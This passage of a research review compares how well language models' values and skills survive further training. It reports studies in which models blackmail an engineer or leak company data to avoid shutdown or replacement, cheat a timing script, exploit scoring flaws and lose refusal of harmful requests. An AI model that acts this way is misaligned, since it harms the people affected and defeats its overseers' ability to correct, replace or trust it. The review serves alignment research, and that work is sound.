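Their results for individual models are less tidy. The fall in harmful answers comes entirely from two models that grew out of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without training as an assistant, which answered about 60% of the prompts harmfully to begin with. Such a model had little refusal to lose. Three of the six did start as finished chat models, and all three got slightly worse:

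| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on reasoning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on reasoning (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

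These figures pool all five collections. On BeaverTails, by far the biggest, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after RL, which is hard to attribute to chance. This doesn't change the main finding that RL did much less damage than SFT from the same starting point. However, other groups trained the two SFT models on their own data, so differences in the training examples, and not only the method, could explain some of the gap.

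Harmon and colleagues tested the s1.1 models, one of which appears in this table, for knowledge and found little forgetting in any category. Together, the two studies show that SFT on a small set of reasoning examples left the 32-billion-parameter model's knowledge mostly in place, while its harmful answers rose from about one in ten to more than four in ten. Of the results on released chat models, this is probably the clearest case of a value weakening while knowledge held.

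The new training may have done more than make s1.1 forget its safety training. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller base model from the same family that was never trained as an assistant, gave harmful answers to 26% of the prompts. If the larger base model behaves similarly, s1.1 gave harmful answers far more often than it would have from losing its safety training alone. The new examples must then have pushed it towards compliance, or made it better at giving full answers to anything. The comparison is rough, because the sizes differ and a base model may ramble instead of answering. The prompts also told every model to think step by step, which could favour the behaviour that the reasoning examples had taught.

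Cho and colleagues have a theory of why RL spares refusal. They treat the model as first picking an approach r to a prompt and then writing an answer along those lines. Each approach has some chance g(r) of success and some chance s(r) of being safe. Training rewards success but also charges a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best model under this objective takes each approach's original probability, multiplies it by w(r) = exp(g(r) / β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. It follows that

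change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the mean are over the original model's approaches. Suppose a model has two equally likely approaches to a prompt, one always safe and the other never safe. If both earn the same reward, safety stays at 50%. If the unsafe one earns enough to triple its weight, safety drops to 25%.

Safety therefore stays exactly the same if it's statistically independent of success. That seems a mild assumption for harmful requests, since responses to them receive no mathematics reward. But the proof also assumes the model can adjust its approach to each prompt separately. In a real network, the same weights handle algebra and questions about robbing a bank, and this sharing makes forgetting possible. If prompts were separate, SFT on harmless data wouldn't weaken refusal either, so the theory can't explain the difference the experiments found.

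When independence fails, the change in safety is still at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. This bound is often too loose to be useful. If a model succeeds in half of its attempts before training and all of them afterwards, the divergence is at least 1, so safety could change by 100 percentage points without exceeding the bound.

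A more promising clue is that in RL, as in the self-training experiment by Fraser and colleagues, a model learns from answers it produced itself. Refusal mostly survived in both cases. Thede and colleagues also tried RL with a learned reward for legal answers instead of a checking program, and their measures changed by only about −4% on average.

### Honesty under fine-tuning

Much less of this evidence concerns honesty. Thede and colleagues list 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models and report that none measured faithfulness, meaning whether a model's claims stay within the evidence. Guo and colleagues included truthfulness in the combined score that fell so sharply in *SafeAnchor*, but that score can't show how much of the fall was due to truthfulness.

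*CapTrack* includes two tests relevant to honesty. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. RAGTruth tests whether a model's answer adds claims that a supplied text doesn't support. Scores for their category fell by less than 5% in every model family and with every training method. If these tests measure honesty, it was one of the behaviours that declined least in the study, and it held up better than mathematics or the use of other languages.

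That is doubtful, because a model can do badly on TruthfulQA if it has learned a misconception, and badly on RAGTruth if it misreads the source text. Neither test detects a model that has learned the truth but outputs something else, or one that guesses confidently when it should answer "I don't know".

A third test comes closer to measuring whether a model admits ignorance. Thede and colleagues took long prompts that end in a question and cut off the last 100 tokens, which removed the question. A good reply would notice that something is missing. They scored how often a model tried to respond instead of refusing, and this fell by 17.5% in the Llama models and 54.9% in the Gemma models after SFT on the legal data. They treat the fall as a loss because the models had become more likely to turn the user away. But declining to answer a missing question is arguably more honest than inventing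 an answer, and the score doesn't show whether the models would otherwise have invented one or pointed out that the question was missing.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests and more incomplete ones, so it doesn't simply make the model more willing to answer everything.

Slightly contaminated data is a separate worry, because a developer might not notice a few bad examples in a large dataset. Narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code, can cause broad bad behaviour (emergent misalignment). None of the fine-tuning experiments here tested how a small share of false or misleading answers affects honesty. So far, truthfulness scores barely moved in one good study, which is little evidence of whether a model stays candid.

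### How well protective methods work

Researchers have spent decades developing methods to stop neural networks forgetting, and several of these methods help models keep refusing harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) taught base models safe behaviour with 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked risky. They then trained the models to solve mathematics problems, judge whether film reviews were positive, or write Python code, and compared plain fine-tuning with six methods meant to preserve the safe behaviour.

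- Dark experience replay (DER) keeps a small store of safety examples, along with the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. Later training penalises the model for departing from those scores.
- A-GEM also keeps safety examples but doesn't train on them directly. It checks whether each update for the new task would make the model worse on the stored examples, and if so removes the part of the update that does the harm.
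- Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses no stored examples. It penalises changes in the model's internal activity on the new data.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters for safety and makes the important ones costly to move.
- MagMax works after training. It combines the weights of the safe model and the fine-tuned one, and for each weight keeps whichever change was larger.

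These results are for Llama 2 7B. The harmful answers column gives the average over three sets of harmful requests, and the other columns give scores on the newly learned task.

| Method | Harmful answers after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful answers after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
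| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Training on film reviews did little harm even without protection, leaving 6.2% of answers harmful. Replay experiments usually leave it unclear whether the extra examples preserve refusal or teach it again. Two of these methods help to settle that. LwF never shows the model another refusal, so it has no examples from which to reteach refusal. A-GEM only removes harmful parts of an update and doesn't add any push towards refusing. Both kept harmful answers below 5%. Refusal can therefore survive new training without being retaught, though these methods lower mathematics scores by a few points.

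Replay has worked less well in finished commercial models. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 safety examples mixed in, it rose to 21.8%, and with 1,000, to 22.1%. They suggest that imitating a few refusals can't replace the more elaborate RL that OpenAI had used.

Alssum and colleagues also trained models on data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful, then checked whether the models refused too often. After DER, the models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked risky, compared with 1% to 3% after LwF. They give no figure for the models before this training, so the models may already have been refusing some of these requests. DER still worked when the share of harmful examples grew, but LwF failed.

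The plain fine-tuning results may not carry over to real products. Mathematics was the worst of the three tasks for refusal in this experiment, but Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused after training on mathematics problems. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is how firmly earlier training had established the value. Meta had put Llama through a full post-training process, while Alssum and colleagues gave their models a single short round of safety training. Alssum and colleagues' scores also measure the skill that the model was learning at the time, so they don't show how well it would have kept an older skill.

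Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, put the protection in earlier, before anyone fine-tunes the model. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward. Their method maximises the lowest average reward that any nearby model could have, where "nearby" means within a set distance of the current model's output probabilities. This works out to maximising

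−λ log E[exp(−r / λ)]

where r is the reward for an answer and λ sets how cautious the training is. The formula gives extra weight to bad answers. Take one model that always earns 0.8 and another that earns 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.8, but with λ = 0.5 the first still scores 0.8 and the second only 0.59. As λ grows, the difference disappears and the method turns back into ordinary RL.

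Models trained this way kept more of their safety through later fine-tuning, and the method also protected mathematical skill. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then on code, and those given the robust training had 22% higher accuracy on a mathematics test afterward than those given ordinary RL. If the same method protects both refusal and mathematical skill, later training probably erodes them for at least partly the same reasons.

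They also fine-tuned safety-trained models of several sizes on school mathematics, with settings ranging from gentle to aggressive. Scores for both safety and general helpfulness fell as the models moved further from where they started. Larger models lost less of both.

The table sets the main results side by side. A dash means that the study didn't measure that side in a comparable way.

| Study | Later training | Skill retained | Value retained |
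|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | SFT on Alpaca | Sound on harmless tasks, by their account | Harmfulness rate up from 5.5% to 31.8% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and from 0.3% to 16.1% (Llama 2) |
| Fraser and colleagues | SFT on everyday instructions | – | Harmful compliance up in every case, but only slightly when the model trained on its own answers |
| Thede and colleagues | SFT on legal data | Knowledge and basic skills −4.3% (Llama), −11.3% (Gemma), stable (Qwen) | Truthfulness and faithfulness down by less than 5% |
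| Thede and colleagues | DPO on legal data | Reasoning −1.2% (Llama) | Refusal of unsafe requests −7.1% (Llama), −1.1% (Qwen) |
| Harmon and colleagues | SFT on a few reasoning examples | Less than 10% of answers forgotten | – |
| Cho and colleagues | SFT on reasoning, including one of the same models | – | Harmful answers up by 15 and 34 points |
| Cho and colleagues | RL on mathematics or code | Mathematics steady or better | Harmful answers up by 1 to 4 points in chat models |
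| Alssum and colleagues | SFT on mathematics, unprotected | – | 66.0% harmful answers |
| Alssum and colleagues | The same, with LwF | – | 2.7% harmful answers |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | Code after mathematics, with robust training | Mathematics accuracy 22% higher than after ordinary RL | – |

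## Values taught early and followed through later training

Most of the chat models in these fine-tuning studies did not learn to refuse until post-training. Other researchers have taught a model a value earlier, often before it was an assistant, and then measured how much of the value remained after further training. Their results are the main evidence that values can last. But few of these researchers also measured a skill over the same training, so a value that survived may still have faded faster than a skill would have.

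### Pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They used about 500 billion tokens of web text to pretrain each model and 50 billion more for midtraining, and varied only what that text contained about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents, written by other language models, about AI systems that have a chance to deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down, and don't take it. These documents imitated news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the text. For another model, they added documents in which the AI systems do take such chances.

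The test consisted of 4,174 short dilemmas with two options, one aligned and one misaligned. In one of them, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the dilemmas and left out the rest. These are the results before any post-training:

| What the training text contained about AI | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
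|---|---|---|
| The usual web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the ordinary model, at 45%, is closer to having no preference than to having a bad one.

All four models then went through the same post-training, first SFT on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens over two passes) and then DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. About 150,000 of the conversations concerned safety, but these mainly taught the models not to help with dangerous or toxic requests and gave them little practice at the honesty and restraint described in the documents.

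After post-training, Tice and colleagues tested the models with a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. The gap had been 36 percentage points before post-training and was now 25, so 69% of it remained (78% in log-odds). It narrowed only because the ordinary model improved. The comparison is slightly inexact because the earlier test did not include the instruction. Without the instruction, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI became slightly more misaligned during post-training.

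The amount of training doesn't seem to explain why the value lasted, because it survived almost as well when it was taught late and with about a tenth of the documents. One model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents throughout base training, more than in the whole SFT stage that followed. Tice and colleagues trained another version on only 500 million tokens of documents, added at the end of base training. After post-training, this version made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the first model.

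After post-training, the model given documents about badly behaved AI throughout its training chose misaligned options less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that has already appeared often in the model's training data. But when they added these documents only late in base training, some of the harm remained after post-training.

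They also gave the finished models seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other skills. The ordinary model averaged 49%, and the models trained on good examples averaged 45% to 47%. This comparison measures how much teaching the value reduced skill. It doesn't show which skills faded in post-training, because it compares finished models with each other, not the same model before and after. Each model was also trained only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

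More fundamentally, a two-option question may not measure a value at all. A model that has read thousands of stories about AI systems declining to deceive people could pick the expected answer just from knowing how such stories go. Its answer may not show what it would do with real tools and a real opportunity to deceive.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined that question in a frontier model. The effects of the documents about good behaviour lasted through about as much RL on checkable tasks as o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, had received. They showed up on multiple-choice questions and in chat, but less consistently when the model acted as an agent. This tested retention harder than *Alignment Pretraining* did, since the RL rewarded correct answers rather than good conduct. After RL, the models' skills were about equal with or without the documents. Geodesic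 Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has since written that the method is not a complete solution once a model goes through production post-training.

### Early lessons that steer later ones

A value taught early can also survive by changing what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B different synthetic documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In the first copy's documents, the preferences were attributed to a liking for affordable things, and in the second's, to a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical fine-tuning on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences without giving reasons. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions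 on politics. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

Li and colleagues then tried this with a value that matters more for safety. They wrote a set of principles about self-preservation, trained models on documents discussing those principles, and fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations that followed the principles. In the test, the model managed a company's email, learned that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this, for example by leaking company data. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

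Here the later training also reinforced the value, so the result doesn't show that the value would have lasted through training that didn't. The documents also helped less when there was more later training. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions were close to zero, so a harder test might still have shown a difference.

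Nathan Hu draws a more sceptical conclusion from experiments in which a small Claude model learned from synthetic documents to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. Later SFT or RL reduced the tendency. Hu takes this as evidence that, in the long run, a model's starting point matters less than what training rewards, especially for less capable models. But developers would want to remove this tendency, and ordinary post-training may well have worked against it.

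### Compassion after training on help or on code

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) followed compassion for animals, a value that developers rarely train for or against. They started from a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about this value, then trained copies of it further on either everyday help or coding. For SFT on everyday help, they used Dolly, one of the datasets that weakened refusal in the experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Fraser and colleagues.

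The test has 30 questions in English about situations involving animals, and another model scores the answers on criteria such as whether they recognise that the animals can suffer.

| Training after the compassion documents | Examples | Compassion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.2% |
| SFT on coding | 5,000 | 65.2% |
| SFT on everyday help | 5,000 | 35.7% |
| RL on coding | 1,500 | 30.3% |
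| RL on everyday help | 1,500 | 15.4% |

(An earlier version of the paper gave 32.0% and 18.7% for the two RL results, which it averaged differently.)

SFT on coding made no clear difference, since a change of five points is within the noise on 30 questions. The same amount of SFT on everyday help removed about 40% of the raw score, so how well the value lasted depended heavily on the subject of the later training. The result also held in other languages, even though all the later training was in English. On 84 questions in languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Vietnamese, the model trained on coding scored 25.6 points higher than the one trained on everyday help.

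RL did more damage than SFT, even though it used fewer than a third as many examples. Cho and colleagues found the opposite for refusal, but in their RL a program checked the answers. Seawell and colleagues used learned reward models, which score an answer by how well it matches human preferences, and they suspect that these models gave no credit for concern about animals or even penalized it. They also used different reward models for coding and for helpfulness, so the subject may not be the only reason the two RL results differ.

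It's hard to tell from these scores how much the models retained without knowing what a Llama model that never saw the compassion documents would score. The model trained on Dolly kept 51% of what the documents had taught if that score would be 10%, but 19% if it would be 30%.

The closest measure of skill in this experiment is a set of control questions within the same test. The score on these fell from 56% to 22% after SFT on Dolly and rose to 78% after SFT on coding. So the model trained on Dolly declined at least as much on the controls as on compassion, and Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that it may have lost general ability. Style may also account for some of the drop. When a farmer asked how to deal with wild horses on a cattle property, the model trained on Dolly gave a short plan for culling and fencing, with prices. The one trained on coding also put culling first, but then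 discussed ethics, fertility control and rehoming. SFT can shorten answers, as it did in Thede and colleagues' experiments, and a short answer has less room to mention an animal's suffering.

Seawell and colleagues also ran a broader test of moral reasoning, but the results varied too much between runs to be very informative. In one run, which had 67 English questions, the model trained on coding scored 25.5 points higher than the one trained on Dolly. In another run, which also had 67 English questions but added Hindi and Malay ones, the gap on the English questions was 2.8 points.

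### Political stances through SFT and preference training

Developers usually follow SFT with training on preferences, such as DPO. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured what each stage did to the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models take on 11 contested topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. They put 550 questions to the models at many points during training and drew five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the position in question, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging over all the answers on a topic gives the model's value on that topic:

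v(topic) = (average p(support), average p(neutral), average p(oppose))

Drift is v at the end of a training stage minus v at the start. If a model's v goes from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its support, the first number, has drifted by +0.2.

SFT changed the stances substantially and quickly. SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of staying neutral on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was already near its peak after 9% of the training. SFT on Alpaca hardly changed the probability of staying neutral but raised the probability of support by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions.

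The stance these models learned in pretraining did not last, while the value in *Alignment Pretraining* persisted through about 4 billion tokens of SFT. This is probably because WildChat contains many discussions of opinions, so training on it taught the model a new way to answer the kind of question the test used. The SFT data in *Alignment Pretraining* contained much less that was relevant to whether an AI should deceive its developers.

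Preference training then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets of paired responses with three training methods, and call the drift minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no share moved by more than 0.13 on one of the datasets. It's more doubtful for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another, more than Alpaca had shifted support for immigration.

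The better and worse responses in preference datasets often differ in style or tone but take the same side, and the researchers suspected that this was why the stances survived. To check, they made 9,453 new pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Training the small Llama model with DPO to prefer the supporting responses raised its support for immigration by 0.53, while training it to prefer the opposing ones moved it only part of the way towards opposition.

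Training on the same new pairs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older RL method, left support for immigration almost unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and weakening the penalty did allow more drift. The stances therefore lasted when the later data didn't contrast them or when the method kept the model close to the SFT model. This is a weaker kind of durability than withstanding real pressure to change. The researchers also ran standard skill tests to check that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the models in general, but they didn't compare how well skills and stances lasted.

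### Claude's values through reinforcement learning

Developers have also reported on values in their own models. They use much more realistic training than outside researchers can, but publish fewer numbers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and has the chance to blackmail an engineer. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials. A longer account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, traces this behavior mainly to pretraining.

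Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was chat, but the test required the model to act through tools. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of that post-training, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that where safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. If they are right, an unwanted value learned in pretraining lasted through a full production post-training.

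To fix this, Kutasov and colleagues changed the early training. They trained base models on stories about AI behaving admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have. They then did a small amount of SFT on general conversations. Training on a large set of such documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of them was specifically about blackmail.

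To find out whether the improvement would last through RL, they prepared four starting snapshots of a small Claude model:

- one with SFT on general data only, mostly ordinary uses such as mathematics and coding
- one with the constitution documents, then the same general data
- one with the documents, then high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
- one with the documents, then conversations about the model's own values

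All four then went through RL. Anthropic reports that the snapshots that started out more aligned stayed ahead throughout on tests of misaligned behaviour, tests of adherence to the constitution and a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues add that the early training and RL worked well together and produced a better final model.

But this RL targeted harmlessness and so reinforced the same values the documents had taught. The lead is therefore good evidence that early training still mattered after later training on the same thing, but much weaker evidence that it would still matter after months of RL on programming tasks. The general SFT stage is more relevant to that case because its data mostly covered skills. The effect of the documents survived this stage, but the stage was small. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to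 cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

None of the three sets of tests measures a general skill such as coding, but Kutasov and colleagues did test one kind of knowledge alongside the value. They tested whether models could recall facts about the constitution and whether they answered open-ended questions in line with it. Before RL, models that did better on one test also tended to do better on the other. RL then improved factual recall but not the open-ended scores, and the researchers say they can't explain why. This is the closest these studies come to a matched comparison, because the models learned the knowledge and the value from the same documents at the same time. The result doesn't show that the value faded, only that the knowledge improved more.

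### Why a trait might survive RL that ignores it

There is a simple reason why RL might leave an early trait in place even when it gives no reward for it. In Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), a model chooses among a few actions. Each action has a score, and a higher score makes the action more likely. A step of RL changes the score of action i in proportion to

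pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the action's current probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. Suppose a model solves a coding task honestly 30% of the time, solves it with a misleading explanation 10% of the time and fails otherwise. If either kind of success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.4. The honest action's score then rises by an amount proportional to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the misleading one's by only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Both pay equally well, but the one that was already more common pulls further ahead.

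By the same arithmetic, a model that starts out mostly misleading becomes more misleading. The toy model has only one task and a handful of actions. Real RL draws a limited number of samples, so luck in the early steps can push the result in either direction. Geodesic Research offers the toy model as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

### Gemini with and without its later training

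Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that stopped after SFT. The researchers made the SFT-only versions by training the pretrained models on Gemini's own SFT data. The production models had also been through RL and the other later stages.

The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. In one programming task, the model could cheat on a timing script instead of writing faster code. The researchers also replayed 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and had another model look for problems in the responses. The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly across these tests, including on unsafe answers, cheating and misaligned decisions. The later stages therefore seem to have preserved faults about as well as good behaviour.

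Google DeepMind had expected RL to matter more, and cautions that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. Similar averages could also hide changes that cancel each other out.

One reader of the post objected that Gemini's safety RL might be weak. If so, the result would be weaker evidence about how to make a model safe but stronger evidence about retention, because the values would have survived a long period of training on other things with little further training on them. The objection is only a guess, though, and the comparison doesn't measure any skills. RL presumably improved the production models' mathematics and coding, but without scores for both versions, those skills can't be compared with the steady safety results.

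A follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), examined three unwelcome traits of the SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a version of Anthropic's test. Removing SFT examples that showed such behaviour often had surprisingly little effect.

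To see where the traits came from, the team trained the pretrained Flash model on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo, an open model, and varied only the source of the answers. The blackmail and the doubts about the date remained when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly went away with the original answers in Olmo's data, which came from other models. Pretraining had therefore not made these traits permanent. The distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

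About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts and training on Gemini's answers to the rest also left the doubts about the date nearly unchanged, but keeping the prompts and replacing Gemini's answers to them with the other models' answers removed the doubts. Google DeepMind suggests that when examples are missing, the model learns the trait from related behaviour elsewhere in the data.

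This complicates any claim that a trait lasted, because a new model can pick up an older model's trait by learning from its answers, even if nothing was retained in the weights. The results also differ from those of Anthropic, which traced blackmail mainly to pretraining. Because the two companies' models and training data are different, each explanation could be right for that company's models.

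### Training on bad medical advice

All of this later training was either harmless or meant to improve the model, but OpenAI tried harsher training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) first used RL to strengthen 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The model was rewarded for these traits in only 5% of the RL data, which consisted of realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and business. The other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix.

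The new model did better than a model given the same amount of standard RL on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The gains depended on what was rewarded, since they disappeared on a representative set of tests when the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead.

They then fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, a kind of narrow harmful training that can cause emergent misalignment. The table compares the drop in its scores with the drop for a model that had not been through RL. Higher scores are better.

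| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, as intended. The damage spread much less in the model with beneficial-trait RL. On average, its scores on the three tests outside medicine fell by 0.26 less than the other model's.

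The comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because the comparison model had no RL of any kind. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a large amount of RL on anything might make a model's behaviour harder to change. The right comparison would have been the model with standard RL, which they used in the rest of the paper.

The starting scores also affect how large the protective effect looks. Suppose the model with beneficial-trait RL fell from 0.98 to 0.91 on the alignment questions and the other fell from 0.90 to 0.44. (The sizes of the falls are real, but the starting scores are invented.) The second fall is more than six times as large in points, but if the scores are treated as probabilities, it is only about one and a half times as large in log-odds. The protective effect would still be there, but it would look much smaller.

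Models trained with beneficial-trait RL scored higher than those trained with standard RL on graduate-level science questions (76.2% against 71.5%) and on a software engineering test (30.5% against 23.4%). But those tests were run before the medical fine-tuning, and the results after it cover only health and alignment. Scores on HealthBench, which depend partly on medical knowledge, fell further than the misalignment score did. This doesn't show that skills are less durable than values, because the fine-tuning targeted medical answers directly and affected the other behaviour only through generalisation.

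Tice and colleagues also found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. The value those documents taught had survived both post-training and further fine-tuning on harmless data. How long a value lasts in ordinary training may therefore be a poor guide to how well it withstands training on bad examples.

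## Skills that return after unlearning, and whether values return too

A model that fails a test after further training may still retain what it learned. The best evidence for this comes from unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove specific knowledge, such as private facts or information that could help someone build a weapon, from a trained model. The knowledge often comes back after very little new training. If a model that has lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests regains it as easily, fine-tuning may only have hidden that tendency, and skills and values would differ less in how well they survive further training than test scores suggest.

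The surest way to remove knowledge is to train a new model without it, but that costs too much to repeat for every request. Most methods instead train the existing model a little further. One of the simplest reverses ordinary training on the material to be removed (the forget set) and continues ordinary training on material the model should keep (the retain set):

loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

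Training lowers this total, so the model gets worse at the forget set. A larger α protects everything else more. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject or train the model on wrong answers.

This formula doesn't require the model to remove the knowledge from its weights. The loss falls just as far if the model keeps the facts and learns to block them from its output, which probably takes a smaller change. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such blocking. The researchers taught two models facts about invented authors in several languages, then trained them to unlearn some of the facts. Unlearning mostly changed the later layers, which turn meaning into the words of a particular language, and left the earlier ones largely intact. The researchers recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in one model and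 90% in the other by adjusting the models' internal activity, without retraining them.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining can reveal knowledge that a model kept after unlearning only if the retraining data doesn't supply the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) therefore had a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another, so correct answers on the held-out facts have to come from knowledge still in the weights.

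They count a fact as removed only if the weights no longer depend on which version of it the model learned. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. After successful unlearning, the weights should look the same in both cases, so no retraining on other facts could bring the date back.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, three unlearning methods and 157 questions in each fifth of the data. The measure was:

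recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge had only become harder to reach. This figure doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is still 79% of the original margin over chance. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Even when one method was strong enough to wreck the model's other knowledge, retraining brought back most of the historical dates.

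Recovery was lower for facts that the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people and then had it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, that is close to what guessing would produce. The test can find hidden birth years. In another experiment, they put the facts into the first half of the network's layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so that the facts had to survive. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

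This matters for values because models usually learn to refuse late in training too. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, pretraining knowledge may survive because of how the model learned it, not because knowledge is more durable than values. But they tested only one set of late-learned facts. Xiang and colleagues also used fine-tuning to teach models about invented authors, and much of that knowledge came back after unlearning.

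The method works for facts but not for skills such as coding. Practising one part of coding helps with the others, so there is no independent part to hold out.

### Knowledge that returns during unrelated training

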